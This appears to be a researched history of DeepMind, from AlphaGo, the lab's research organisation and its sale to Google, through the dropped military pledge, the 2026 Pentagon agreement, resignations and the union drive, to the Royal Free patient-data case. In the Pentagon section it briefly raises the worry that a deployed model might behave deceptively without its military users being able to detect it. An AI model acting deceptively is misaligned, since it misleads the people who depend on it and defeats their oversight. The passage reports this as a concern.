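The win gave DeepMind a public standing that no paper could have. In Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), Hassabis said that it fired the "starting gun for the modern AI era", and that OpenAI's founders watched and "wanted a piece of that action". The match may well have encouraged them, but it cannot be why they started OpenAI, which they announced in December 2015, three months before the match and a month before DeepMind published its win over Fan.

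Hassabis also says that Go convinced him the lab was ready for science. He had been waiting for an AI system to produce a new idea, and AlphaGo found strategies that professionals had missed in centuries of play. He told his Stanford audience that DeepMind started AlphaFold as soon as the team returned from Seoul.

The ambition already existed in 2015, when Kumaran and Hassabis hoped that algorithms like DQN would help researchers in climate science, physics, medicine and genomics. But they put a commercial use first, a Google app that could plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Two weeks before the Seoul match, Hassabis promised announcements in health care, robotics and smart assistants. In March 2016 he probably became more confident, and therefore more willing to assign people to a hard scientific problem.

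He maintains that the method mattered more than reaching champion level, which was almost an aside. The record partly supports him, since the team had already published the method in *Nature* when the match began. The team also needed an opponent of Lee's skill to get a measurement that the internal tournament could not provide, although a private match would have worked equally well for that purpose.

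### How the lab ran its projects

Hassabis treated the lab's organisation as a research problem. Business Insider's *DeepMind's CEO outlined the company's 2 major areas of innovation* quotes him as saying DeepMind was running "two experiments", one on AI and one on the best environment for scientific breakthroughs. In 2016 he estimated that he spent at least as much time on the lab's efficiency as on its algorithms.

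At Oxford he described the aim as a blend of academia "in an ideal world" and the best Silicon Valley start-ups. Universities would contribute open-ended thinking and collaboration between disciplines, and start-ups focus, energy and resources. Hodson lists the same elements but says the resources came from Google, which is more accurate for the years after 2014.

DeepMind gave researchers freedom at the start of a project and directed them more closely once it looked promising. *A Peek at the DeepMind Research Process* (Murrell, 2017) summarises press reports that the lab had four main research groups. One worked on neuroscience, and another, called "frontiers", employed physicists and mathematicians to test the most speculative ideas. Hassabis said he had hired 250 of the world's best scientists to "let their creativity run riot".

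Managers formed temporary "strike teams" to pursue specific goals, and AlphaGo's was the best known. Hassabis said that when one researcher had a brilliant idea, three or four people from other areas could take it up almost at once, which he thought rarely happened in a university. The author list grew from seven names on the first Atari paper to 20 on the first AlphaGo paper, including Silver, Kavukcuoglu and Ioannis Antonoglou from the original seven.

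Researchers reported on their progress every two months, and team leaders used the reports to decide who got resources. A university professor with a five-year grant faces no comparable review. The Pong program may have gone about two months without scoring, and a strict reading of the reports could have ended what became the lab's first success, so someone had to decide when a lack of results was acceptable.

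Hassabis used neuroscience partly to decide how long to pursue a technique. He said at Oxford that a manager who likes a technique still has to decide whether to spend five or ten years on it and how many people to assign. Studies of monkeys had suggested that dopamine-releasing cells carry out a form of reinforcement learning. If the brain learns this way, he argued, then reinforcement learning must eventually be able to support general intelligence, so a lab can be patient with it. This argument helps a lab resist short-term pressure, but it is less useful for choosing between two computer programs, because the brain may use the same principle in a very different way.

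The reviews and strike teams suggest that ideas came from researchers and won support on their merits. AlphaGo was less democratic. Hassabis says Go was always the aim, and although researchers were free to find a method, he had picked the problem some twenty years earlier.

The lab recruited heavily from universities and grew from about 80 researchers to 140 in roughly the first year after the sale. It sometimes hired people whose work it was building on. Mnih and six co-authors, including Martin Riedmiller, considered Riedmiller's 2005 method perhaps the closest predecessor of DQN. DeepMind also hired people from fields seldom represented on university research teams. In his 2019 anniversary post, Hassabis mentioned recruits from programme management and games design alongside researchers and engineers.

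By the time DeepMind had more than 250 staff, however, they were split roughly equally between "research" and "applied", according to Business Insider. The applied half worked on uses of the technology, including some for Google. At most, then, about half of the organisation were scientists with complete freedom.

Most of this description comes from Hassabis, directly or through reporters he spoke to. Staff wrote much more about their algorithms than about their managers. To support his claim that the second experiment was going well, Hassabis cited three papers in *Nature* in 18 months. That record is impressive, but DeepMind also had unusually good researchers and Google's computers, and nobody can tell how the same people would have done under another system. The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026) reports that he credits the lab's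 recent speed partly to a return to a "startup or entrepreneurial" way of working.

### Why permission to publish mattered

Academics build their reputations by being first to publish discoveries, so they give up much by joining a company that keeps its results secret. DeepMind required little secrecy in its early years. Its researchers described DQN and AlphaGo in enough detail for others to build on them, and released the code for DQN. By 2019 they were publishing hundreds of papers a year. The lab became more restrictive about publishing once chatbots made its research commercially sensitive.

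The economist Scott Stern tried to measure what this freedom is worth to scientists in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004). Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains why a simple comparison of salaries would mislead. Scientists may accept lower pay in return for taking part in open science. But open science may also make a firm more productive, and its researchers may bargain for a share of the gain. In Stern's model the wage is

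w = A × [b + (φg − t) × S]

where A is the scientist's ability and b is the basic value of that ability to a firm. S is 1 if the firm supports open science and 0 if it does not. The gain in productivity from open science is g, the scientist captures a share φ of it, and t is how much the scientist values doing science. The more open firm pays less only if t is greater than φg.

Economists cannot directly observe a scientist's ability, so if the best scientists earn more and also choose the most open employers, openness will appear to raise pay. Stern avoided this problem by comparing different offers to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral post at a leading university or medical centre, and collected 164 job offers made to 66 people who had received more than one. He asked whether each employer allowed publication, how strongly it rewarded publication,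 and whether the biologist could continue existing research.

Without accounting for who received each offer, Stern found a small positive association between openness and pay that could easily have been chance. When he compared offers to the same person, the association was negative. Williams interprets the main estimate as a discount of about 20% at science-oriented employers, though the coefficient on the logarithm of salary, −0.19, converts to 17%. Stern found a similar pattern when he excluded academic jobs, so lower university salaries alone do not explain it.

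The sample is small, and nobody has repeated the study with DeepMind's job offers. AI researchers were also much scarcer than biologists, so the 20% figure may not apply to them. Still, the study makes it plausible that a lab that let researchers publish freely could attract people whom a secretive competitor would have had to pay more.

It does not establish why they would come. Williams points out that young scientists may accept a lower salary because papers advertise their ability to future employers, and not because they love science. The difference matters to DeepMind because a researcher who enjoys open science has a reason to stay for as long as the policy lasts, while one who wants a visible record becomes easier for competitors to recruit with every paper. There is some evidence that motives also affect the work. *What Makes Them Tick?* (Sauermann and Cohen, 2008), a study of more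 than 11,000 industrial scientists and engineers, found that their motives were related to how innovative they were, even after allowing for effort. Desire for intellectual challenge and desire for pay had different effects.

Freedom to choose a project is a separate benefit, and it gives the employer less control. Williams describes a model by Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein in which scientists demand extra pay to give up that freedom. Early in a line of research, when success is distant and uncertain, an employer does better to let them choose and save on wages. Near the end, when a large payoff is close, it is worth paying them more to direct their work. The model compares universities with firms, but DeepMind reproduced something like both stages within one company, with its exploratory groups and its strike teams.

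Publishing also carried relatively little commercial risk for DeepMind at this stage. Google did not sell Go programs, and it lost no customers if a rival learned how to build a program that played Breakout from pixels.

### Who chose the tests

Competition was already part of DeepMind's research in these years. Mnih and colleagues printed DQN's scores beside the scores of other groups' methods. At Oxford, Hassabis said that Facebook's Go program was weaker than Zen and Crazy Stone, both of which AlphaGo had already beaten. A whole team at DeepMind worked on benchmarks. According to Hodson, the lab also had an internal leaderboard on which teams competed to master virtual worlds.

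DeepMind chose Atari and Go to answer its own research questions, and could leave them once it had the answers. It adopted a collection of Atari games that Marc Bellemare and other academics had built to test general programs. It retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017.

Some current and former researchers at DeepMind and Google told Hodson anonymously that they doubted that concentrating on high scores in simulations would lead to AGI. They thought it made it harder to deal with situations that, unlike games, provide no clear reward. Hassabis had guarded against tests that suited a particular algorithm, but games as a whole suit reinforcement learning very well. The large language models that later overtook this approach had no score to maximise during most of their training.

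Hassabis has always defended tests as "waypoints" towards a distant goal. In the 2026 interview with Fortune, he named AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Gemini as well-chosen examples. He also said that nothing else matters if the lab's models "aren't best in class". Gemini is therefore a different kind of waypoint, because its success depends on how it compares with other companies' models.

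## The terms of the sale to Google and what became of them

AlphaGo trained on Google's computers because DeepMind's founders had sold their company to Google in January 2014. They wanted money and computers for research, and a say in how Google would use the results. They got the money but lost most of their say over the next twelve years.

### Why the founders sold

In 2013 DeepMind had a growing staff and a program that could play seven Atari games, but no product that could fund them. Thiel had stopped investing, and with a rich owner Hassabis would not have to look for new investors.

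Hassabis already understood that success in AI would depend on who could afford to keep going, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race*, which draws on Mallaby's biography. Axios says Google's cash has let DeepMind's scientists pursue research without worrying much about revenue. When an Axios reporter asked Hassabis at Davos whether he felt pressure to make money from ads, he said the lab felt no "immediate pressure" to make "knee-jerk decisions". At the time, OpenAI was testing ads and projecting losses of $14 billion for 2026.

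Hassabis spent several of the intervening years trying to get out of the arrangement, so he can hardly have thought it ideal, even though the sale now looks like far-sighted financing.

Google did not announce a price, and reports differ. Mobile Marketing Magazine put it at $500 million when the news broke. IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021) gives "a reported $600m", and Mallaby gives $650 million.

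### What Google agreed to

The founders asked for a research budget, a base in London, an ethics and safety board, and a ban on military use of their technology. DeepMind stayed in London, and its accounts show that Google funded it generously.

Hodson's 2019 article describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, a contract that senior London barristers drew up as part of the sale. It gave the board, called the Ethics Board, control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever the lab might create it. One of Hodson's sources considered this solid legal protection for the founders. Another said that all three founders sat on the board, whose membership was secret.

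The agreement covered only AGI. It did not apply to a program that played Go or a system for recommending apps, so Google could use everything the lab had built without asking the panel. The founders probably accepted this because they were most worried about a machine that could match people at everything. But AI systems have become more capable gradually, so someone would have to declare that one of them was AGI, and Google would have strong commercial reasons to delay that declaration.

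The military ban is harder to assess. Alex Turner, a research scientist who resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, describes it in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) as an explicit promise that the lab's AI would never be used for military or weapons purposes. Neither company has published the sale contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a court would have enforced the promise. Someone would also have had to sue Google, and the founders, who had negotiated the terms, worked for Google after the sale.

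The ban had little effect on Google's business in 2014, when DeepMind's best-known program played Breakout. It became a significant commercial constraint after 2023, when the merged lab's main product was Gemini, which Google wanted to sell to as many large customers as possible.

### The oversight meeting at SpaceX

The founders first tried to make the ethics board work. Its members met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. Mallaby describes the meeting as a failure in an excerpt from his book printed in the magazine Colossus. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) calls it the board's only meeting and reports that Musk left believing the people from Google did not intend to limit their own power.

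Musk helped found OpenAI, a direct competitor, later that year. This exposed a practical difficulty with outside oversight of an AI lab. People who know enough to judge the work, and care enough to attend, may also want to build the technology themselves. A lab has good reason to withhold its plans from a potential competitor, but board members need to see those plans to oversee them.

In 2015 Google created Alphabet, a parent company that could own separate businesses alongside Google. The reorganisation gave DeepMind's leaders another possible solution, and they began to seek a similar separation, with a governing board that Google would not control.

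### Project Mario

Hassabis and Suleyman code-named their attempt to regain independence Project Mario. According to Mallaby's Colossus, they proposed a nine-member board with three people from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three outsiders.

The plan appealed to the founders because of how it divided the votes. If the board decided by simple majority, a motion would need five votes, so neither DeepMind nor Alphabet could win without at least two of the outsiders. The founders would no longer need Google's goodwill to stop a dangerous use of their technology, but they would also lose the power to act alone, so the proposal was more than a bid for personal control.

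The same division of votes was a serious drawback for Alphabet, which would have gone from owning DeepMind outright to holding a third of the votes. It could then have been outvoted on decisions about technology that its own products used.

If Alphabet refused, the founders planned to leave and start again with outside money. Axios reports that they persuaded LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman to pledge $1 billion towards an independent DeepMind, and that lawyers and bankers worked for three years to get Google to let the lab go. The founders could not take the company's patents or computers, but they could threaten to take the researchers, whom Google would have found very hard to replace.

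Sundar Pichai, who ran Google from 2015 and Alphabet as well from December 2019, objected that AI was central to Google. He was right on his own terms, because a company that depends on AI for its search engine, advertising and cloud business would take a large risk by handing control of its leading AI lab to a board that could outvote it. He also had a duty to shareholders, who had paid for the lab. The founders held that AGI would be too important for any single company to control, but they had sold their lab to a single company, and Pichai had no obligation to reopen the deal.

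The talks ended in 2021. Hassabis told staff on a video call in April, Parmy Olson reported in the Wall Street Journal the following month. He said an ethics board would still review the lab's research and its uses, but senior Google executives would hold most of the seats, which would let them control it. The founders had originally asked for a panel that could restrain Google.

Hassabis appears to have concluded that formal structures are unreliable. Turner quotes his view that such a board "probably wouldn't do the right thing" under real pressure. Hassabis has since put more faith in mutual trust and in taking part in Google's decisions. The failure at SpaceX gives him some grounds for this view. However, as Turner points out, he reached it only after Pichai had refused him the board, and someone who takes part in those decisions faces the same pressures as a board member, along with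 loyalty to colleagues and a financial stake in the company.

### Who paid for the research

The accounts DeepMind filed at Companies House, which cover its UK business during the years of the talks, help to explain why the founders had so little bargaining power.

| Year | Revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | £54 million | Loss of £302 million |
| 2018 | £103 million | Loss of £470 million |
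| 2019 | £266 million | Loss of £477 million |
| 2020 | £826 million | Profit of £44 million |

Most of the spending went on people. Staff and related costs nearly doubled from £200 million in 2017 to £398 million in 2018, then reached £467 million in 2019. Google covered the gap between income and spending largely with loans. In the 2019 accounts, a Google company in Ireland waived £1.1 billion of debt and interest that DeepMind owed it.

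By 2019 DeepMind had a rich parent company, as had Bell Labs, the lab Hassabis took as his model. DeepMind had borrowed more than any university department could have, and its parent forgave the debt, which few investors would have done.

At 2019 exchange rates, the $1 billion Hoffman pledged would have covered DeepMind's losses for about twenty months if those losses had stopped growing. Hassabis and Suleyman would have had to raise more money almost at once.

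DeepMind made its 2020 profit by selling research and services to other Alphabet companies at prices agreed within the group, so the profit did not show that it could support itself. Its revenue more than tripled that year, though it launched no major product of its own. The work may well have been worth the price to Google, since DeepMind's methods improved several Google services, but the accounts cannot show what an outside buyer would have paid. If DeepMind had become independent, it would have lost its lender and nearly all its customers at once.

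Google's funding was generous, and it made independence impractical. Google did not use this position to turn the lab into an ordinary product team during these years. The same funding supported the development of AlphaFold, which earned nothing from most of its users.

### The ban on military work

Google's promise to the founders was private, and its public commitments came in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to bring AI into drone operations. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* reports that the protest pushed Google to abandon the project.

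Google then published AI principles with a section headed "Applications we will not pursue". This section ruled out weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". As a result, Google dropped its bid for a $10 billion military contract the same year, as Turner notes.

In 2018, DeepMind and its three founders signed a pledge, organised by the Future of Life Institute, not to take part in or support the development, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack people without human control. Jeff Dean, who later became Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of Gemini, also signed. The pledge was narrower than the 2014 promise because it did not rule out other kinds of military work.

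Neither document bound Google as a contract would have. Google could rewrite its principles whenever it liked, and it did so on 4 February 2025. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the new version, which dropped the section on weapons and surveillance. Google instead promised to judge each project by whether the likely benefits substantially outweigh the harms.

Hassabis makes a serious argument that governments and companies in democracies need to work together on AI so that democratic values prevail. China's armed forces are developing AI, and democracies may be worse off if their best laboratories refuse to help defend them. Many people who supported the ban in 2018 changed their minds about military work after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

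He has also told staff that the principles have not changed, which is difficult to reconcile with the text. He may mean that reviewers still consider the same dangers. But the 2018 version ruled out certain contracts in advance, while the 2025 version leaves every contract open to discussion. Turner objects that people make commitments in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of them later.

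### The Pentagon agreement of April 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept contracts for "any lawful use" of their systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already had a military contract that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and it refused to give up these limits. According to Fortune (2026), the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk" and ordering the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

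More than 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified military work. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reports that Google signed its agreement with the Pentagon hours after the letter became public on Monday 27 April. Google didn't announce the deal to its staff, and Turner learned of it late that night from a messaging group.

The agreement allows the Pentagon to use Gemini on classified networks. It says only that the AI "should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate safeguards, and Turner maintains that this wording is not binding. He also wrote at the time that Google had accepted it could not veto particular uses and had agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. He considers the terms weaker than those OpenAI obtained.

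Classified use also weakens oversight in practice. Customers normally send requests to Google's servers, where Google can look for misuse, but classified military networks are not connected to commercial ones. Managers reassured staff that the Pentagon would only have access through an API, the standard interface through which one program sends requests to another. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's closed network, where the API still works but no information returns to Google. He also worries that the Pentagon may lack specialists to check whether the model is behaving deceptively.

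If he is right about the set-up, Google will have trouble applying its new test, because a company cannot weigh the benefits of a use against the harms if it never learns what the use was. Turner adds that even Anthropic's chief executive did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

### Turner's attempt to stop it

Turner's campaign is the most thoroughly documented example so far of how an employee could try to influence such a decision. His original aim was different. In January 2026, after federal officers had killed two people, he set out to stop Google from selling cloud services to American immigration agencies. He concluded that Google could ignore threats to leave from a hundred ordinary engineers, but not from a few people it could not replace.

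He therefore focused on Dean. About 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to oppose a deal without limits. In March Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, as did 18 Google DeepMind employees, eight of them at Turner's prompting. Turner cites a New York Times report that the brief made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because they feared the company might withdraw as it had in 2018.

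He also spent his holidays writing a 25-page counterproposal. Its contract terms would have prohibited autonomous targeting without human control and the untargeted profiling of people, but allowed uses such as missile defence. A seven-member review body, with two seats for Google's cloud business, would have examined military contracts and could have delayed a deal by at most ten days. Google's leaders could have overruled it, but the company's AI staff would have learned of this in a yearly report.

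This plan was far more modest than Project Mario. The founders had wanted a board that could outvote Alphabet, whereas Turner wanted only to make it embarrassing for Pichai to ignore advice. He had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Members of their teams told Turner that a response would take months. Google signed less than four weeks later, and Turner never received an assessment.

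Turner reasons that if Dean had threatened to resign, the agreement would contain at least one binding limit. That inference is weaker than he suggests. He does not know what Dean said to Pichai in private, and he acknowledges that a senior person he does not name worked hard to prevent the deal. He also accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, in which case a threat could have succeeded only by persuading Google to give up the contract.

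His evidence on the process is stronger. Senior managers assured him throughout March that Google would never sign an agreement for all lawful uses, but he wrote a memo explaining why he expected it to. Google did sign one, and he resigned soon afterwards. He published his account on 15 July.

### Google's case

Google says it is supporting national security as part of a broad group of companies, and the group is indeed broad. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) cites a 1 May announcement that named eight companies with agreements for classified networks, and Fortune lists OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among those that accepted similar terms. The Pentagon would still have had several suppliers if Google had refused.

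The company also says it shares the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. A spokesperson told the BBC, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026), that Google follows a consistent process for reviewing public contracts and checks them against its AI principles. There is some evidence that the process works, since Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which Turner counts in its favour.

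Google also has a democratic argument on its side. Elected governments decide what their armed forces may lawfully do, and many people would rather leave that decision to them than to the executives of a technology company. A supplier that writes its own limits into a contract is overriding part of that decision. The staff reply that the law has not caught up with AI. Turner points out, for example, that legislators wrote surveillance statutes before software could analyse everyone's data at once, so much of what he fears may be legal.

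Refusal would also have hurt Google, which has large government contracts and was defending itself against the same administration in competition cases. The government's treatment of Anthropic showed what might follow, although a federal judge later called it "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation". These pressures make the decision easier to understand, but the conditions of 2014 were supposed to withstand pressures of this kind.

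Google could easily have done more. It could have told its staff about the deal itself, and Hassabis could have explained how he reconciles it with the pledge he signed. Turner lists three honest options for a signatory: give such an explanation, say plainly that they no longer hold to the pledge and why, or resign.

### Resignations and the gag clause

Several other employees left. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had said he was "incredibly ashamed" of the agreement, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to control how the Pentagon used its AI and only limited ways to find out.

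Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, followed later that month. In an interview for Biddle's *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), she called DeepMind "a dream company" that had seemed devoted to research. She joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. She began to have doubts after learning about Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel, including its military. The day after news of the Pentagon deal, she stopped working and took sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

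Dean left in August to found a company with three colleagues. Other researchers were leaving that summer over pay and strategy. Turner credits him with honouring his pledge but concedes that no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) nevertheless lists the protest resignations among the pressures on Google at the time.

The number of public critics probably understates the discontent. Liguori's contract forbade her to criticise the company for the rest of her life, and BBC interviewees said colleagues were afraid to speak. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, reports that Google has been considering changes to existing contracts since Liguori made the clause public. Google says staff can safely raise concerns through dedicated channels and that it has strict policies against retaliation.

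One current employee told the BBC to expect "a changing of the guard", because people who joined for the original mission could leave and there were plenty of younger candidates to replace them. In Schein's terms, such departures could also affect the company's culture, because the employees most likely to resign over the 2014 promise are also the most likely to pass it on to newcomers.

### The union drive

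Staff in London also tried to gain influence without leaving. They began campaigning after Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, according to a WIRED report that Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) summarises. In May 2026 they formally asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite.

They wanted Google to restore the pledge and stop the Israeli and American militaries from using its AI. Computer Weekly reports that 98% of CWU members at DeepMind voted for the request. The vote is weak evidence of opinion across the lab, because the unions have not published their membership, and people who have already joined a union are likely to want it recognised. Google told Fortune that there had been no vote among employees generally.

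Morningstar's *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* reports that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through Acas, the public body that mediates in British labour disputes. The CWU welcomed the offer. By November its national officer for technology, John Chadfield, was complaining that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A company spokesperson replied that Google had acted in good faith and listened to the union's opponents as well as its supporters.

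Google did open its British offices that month to recruiters from another union, Prospect. Stan attributes this to a new law that gives unions a right to enter workplaces (*Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, 2026).

On 12 November the CWU and Unite applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a company to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result Google would have to respect. Bot Mutiny puts the number of eligible staff at roughly 1,000, in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn puts it at 1,200. On 1 December Steinhorn wrote that the vote would take place soon, but had no date for it.

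Staff hope to win a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, particularly on systems that automate killing or enable indiscriminate surveillance, but even a clear victory might not give them that right. Steinhorn, whose article is sympathetic to the union, reports that management considers bargaining limited to matters such as holiday pay and hours. British law partly supports management. A union that wins recognition through the committee can insist on negotiating over pay, hours and holidays, but an employer has to discuss other subjects only if it has agreed to.

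Like Hassabis and Suleyman in Project Mario, the organisers would then have to rely on being hard for Google to replace. Liguori thinks AI companies could not withstand a strike, because their models need constant maintenance, though she does not believe one is close. One advantage of a union over the founders' plan is that its members can put pressure on Google together without having to raise a billion dollars and leave.

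## DeepMind Health and the Royal Free hospital data

While Suleyman and Hassabis were seeking independence from Google, Suleyman led the lab's first direct attempt to improve medicine. He launched DeepMind Health in February 2016 with Streams, an app for doctors and nurses at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a group of hospitals in Britain's publicly funded National Health Service (NHS). The app warned them of acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that can follow an infection, dehydration or surgery. The trust cites an estimate of 40,000 deaths a year from the condition.

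The trust and University College London approached DeepMind when the university's work on an earlier detection system ended in 2015, according to Cían Hughes, a doctor who had worked on that system. Hughes later worked for Google and gave this account as its witness in *Prismall v Google UK*, a lawsuit over patients' records. The judge, Heather Williams (2023), drew much of her chronology from his statements.

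### A fixed rule on a phone

Healthy kidneys remove creatinine, a waste product of the muscles, from the blood, so a rising level is a warning sign of kidney injury. In June 2014 NHS England recommended that hospitals adopt a standard rule for detecting such rises. The rule divides a patient's latest creatinine result by a baseline taken from results over the previous year. A ratio of 1.5 or more produces an alert, and ratios of 2 and 3 mark more severe injury. A rise from 80 to 120 micromoles per litre, for example, would just reach the alert threshold.

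Streams applied this rule to new test results and sent any alert to a clinician's iPhone, along with the patient's earlier results and medical history. Clinicians had previously collected that information from several hospital systems. Streams did not use machine learning.

In the main critical study of the project, *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, Powles and Hodson (2017) complained that nobody had adequately explained why an AI company was a good choice to build such an app. DeepMind's leaders saw the app as a first step. In October 2015, the company told an NHS research ethics committee that the national rule could miss cases, misjudge their severity and raise false alarms, and asked to study whether machine learning would do better. The committee approved the study two weeks later, but Google says DeepMind never pursued it.

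### What the hospital handed over

Google's British company signed an eight-page agreement with the Royal Free trust on 29 September 2015. The trust then sent DeepMind past patient records and set up a live feed of new ones. The records covered about 1.6 million patients and could include names, addresses, admissions, test results and codes for earlier diagnoses, including ones unrelated to the kidneys.

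The agreement covered five years of past records. Hughes said the trust sent up to four because much of the older data was unusable. Four years is still much more than the one year the rule uses. Clinicians also wanted to see a patient's history, which justifies some of the difference, but the trust later asked DeepMind to delete everything from before about November 2014.

The agreement permitted uses well beyond kidney injury. It described a platform called Patient Rescue that would support diagnosis and treatment "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems". Powles and Hodson found no clause that restricted the use of AI or kept the records separate from Google's other data, although DeepMind promised publicly that it would never link the records to Google accounts, products or services. In January 2016, DeepMind and the trust signed a non-binding memorandum about future projects, from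 predicting deaths to managing beds.

DeepMind stored the records on separate servers in a secure British data centre and gave few employees access. But neither organisation told the patients or let them opt out. DeepMind's announcement of Streams did not mention the scale of the transfer, which *New Scientist* revealed in April 2016. Hodson wrote both that story and the 2019 history of DeepMind, so in the history he was assessing a controversy that his own reporting had started.

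### The argument over consent

British hospitals rely on implied consent, rather than asking permission each time, when staff open a patient's file for "direct care", meaning the diagnosis and treatment of that individual. The trust and DeepMind argued that Streams was direct care for everyone whose records they had transferred.

Powles and Hodson replied that, by the trust's own figures, kidney injury affected about one in six of its inpatients. Many of the others had never had the relevant blood test, and some had died. They argued that if the chance of a future kidney injury were enough to justify holding a patient's records, DeepMind could hold the records of every patient in the NHS. The trust could have applied for approval under a law that allows hospitals to share confidential records without consent in specific circumstances, but did not.

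Dame Fiona Caldicott, the National Data Guardian, who advised the government on patient confidentiality, concluded that the app could not be providing direct care because clinicians had not yet used it to treat anyone (National Data Guardian, 2016). She repeated this view in a letter of February 2017, as reported in Digital Health's *DeepMind Health received NHS data on inappropriate legal basis, says Dame Caldicott* (2017). The trust had told her office that staff had tested only a prototype, mainly to refine its design and functions. Hughes later contradicted this, telling the court that the tests were not meant to refine the design.

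On 3 July 2017 the data protection regulator, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Denham, ruled that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act. She said in the press release *Royal Free* (ICO, 2017) that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use of their information. Her office found that the trust had breached four of the Act's eight principles, those on lawful processing, excessive data, individual rights and security.

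The ruling was against the trust because it was the "data controller", the organisation legally responsible for the records. DeepMind's formal role was to process them on the trust's instructions. Powles and Hodson had argued that DeepMind made enough decisions of its own to share the responsibility.

Denham did not fine the trust, though she could impose fines of up to £500,000. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017), doubted that the failure met the legal test for a fine, which required that it be likely to cause "substantial damage or substantial distress". Denham instead had the trust promise to establish a proper legal basis, assess the effects on privacy and commission an audit.

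Google disputes part of the finding, and no court has settled the matter. Denham's office concluded that DeepMind had processed all 1.6 million patients' data for the safety tests, whereas Hughes estimated that clinicians had opened the records of only 200 to 300 people. If Hughes is right, far fewer people had their privacy invaded in practice, but the trust still gave a technology company identifiable copies of everyone else's records without asking them.

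DeepMind did not contest the ruling when it came out. Suleyman and King (2017), in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we’ve learned*, wrote that in their determination to have a quick impact they had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". They had thought about what doctors and nurses wanted but had not seen the work as accountable to patients and the public, and they wrote, "We got that wrong." By then DeepMind had replaced the original agreement, begun publishing its contracts with hospitals and appointed nine outside reviewers.

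Linklaters, the law firm that carried out the audit, concluded in 2018 that the trust's use of Streams was lawful. Caldicott still disagreed with the firm about the testing. In July 2019 the Information Commissioner's Office said it had no further concerns about how Streams was using data.

### The lawsuit

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, after the Supreme Court rejected a similar mass action against Google. In April 2022 he sued again, for misuse of private information.

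English law allows one person to represent a group in this way only if all its members have "the same interest". Prismall's lawyers therefore accepted that even the patient with the weakest case needed a realistic chance of winning. Williams imagined a patient who had visited the hospital once, for nothing sensitive, and had not been upset by the transfer. She concluded that this patient's claim would fail, and in May 2023 she dismissed the whole action.

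The Court of Appeal upheld her decision on 11 December 2024. In *Prismall v Google*, Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024) gave the example of a patient who posts on social media about going to hospital with a suspected broken leg, learning that it is only bruised and receiving a painkiller. That patient could not reasonably expect a record of the same facts to remain private.

Google won because of the form of the claim, and the judges did not decide that the transfer was lawful. They noted that individual patients might still sue successfully if they were not too late. They also criticised Google for using newspaper interviews with two patients, one of them Prismall, to support its case. They called this "not an attractive" argument from a company that had used large quantities of medical data for commercial purposes without patients' knowledge or consent. The case never went to trial, so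 their description of how Google used the data is not a finding on disputed evidence. Google maintains that it used the records only for Streams.

### What Streams did for patients

Streams went live in early 2017. Within weeks, nurses said it was saving them up to two hours a day. According to Hughes, the app sent about 52,000 alerts in total, but that figure is not evidence that patients recovered better.

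*Evaluation of a digitally-enabled care pathway for acute kidney injury management in hospital emergency admissions* (Connell et al., 2019) compared emergency patients at the Royal Free before and after the app's launch, and used Barnet Hospital, which did not yet have the app, as a control. The main measure was whether a patient's creatinine had returned to within 20% of baseline by discharge.

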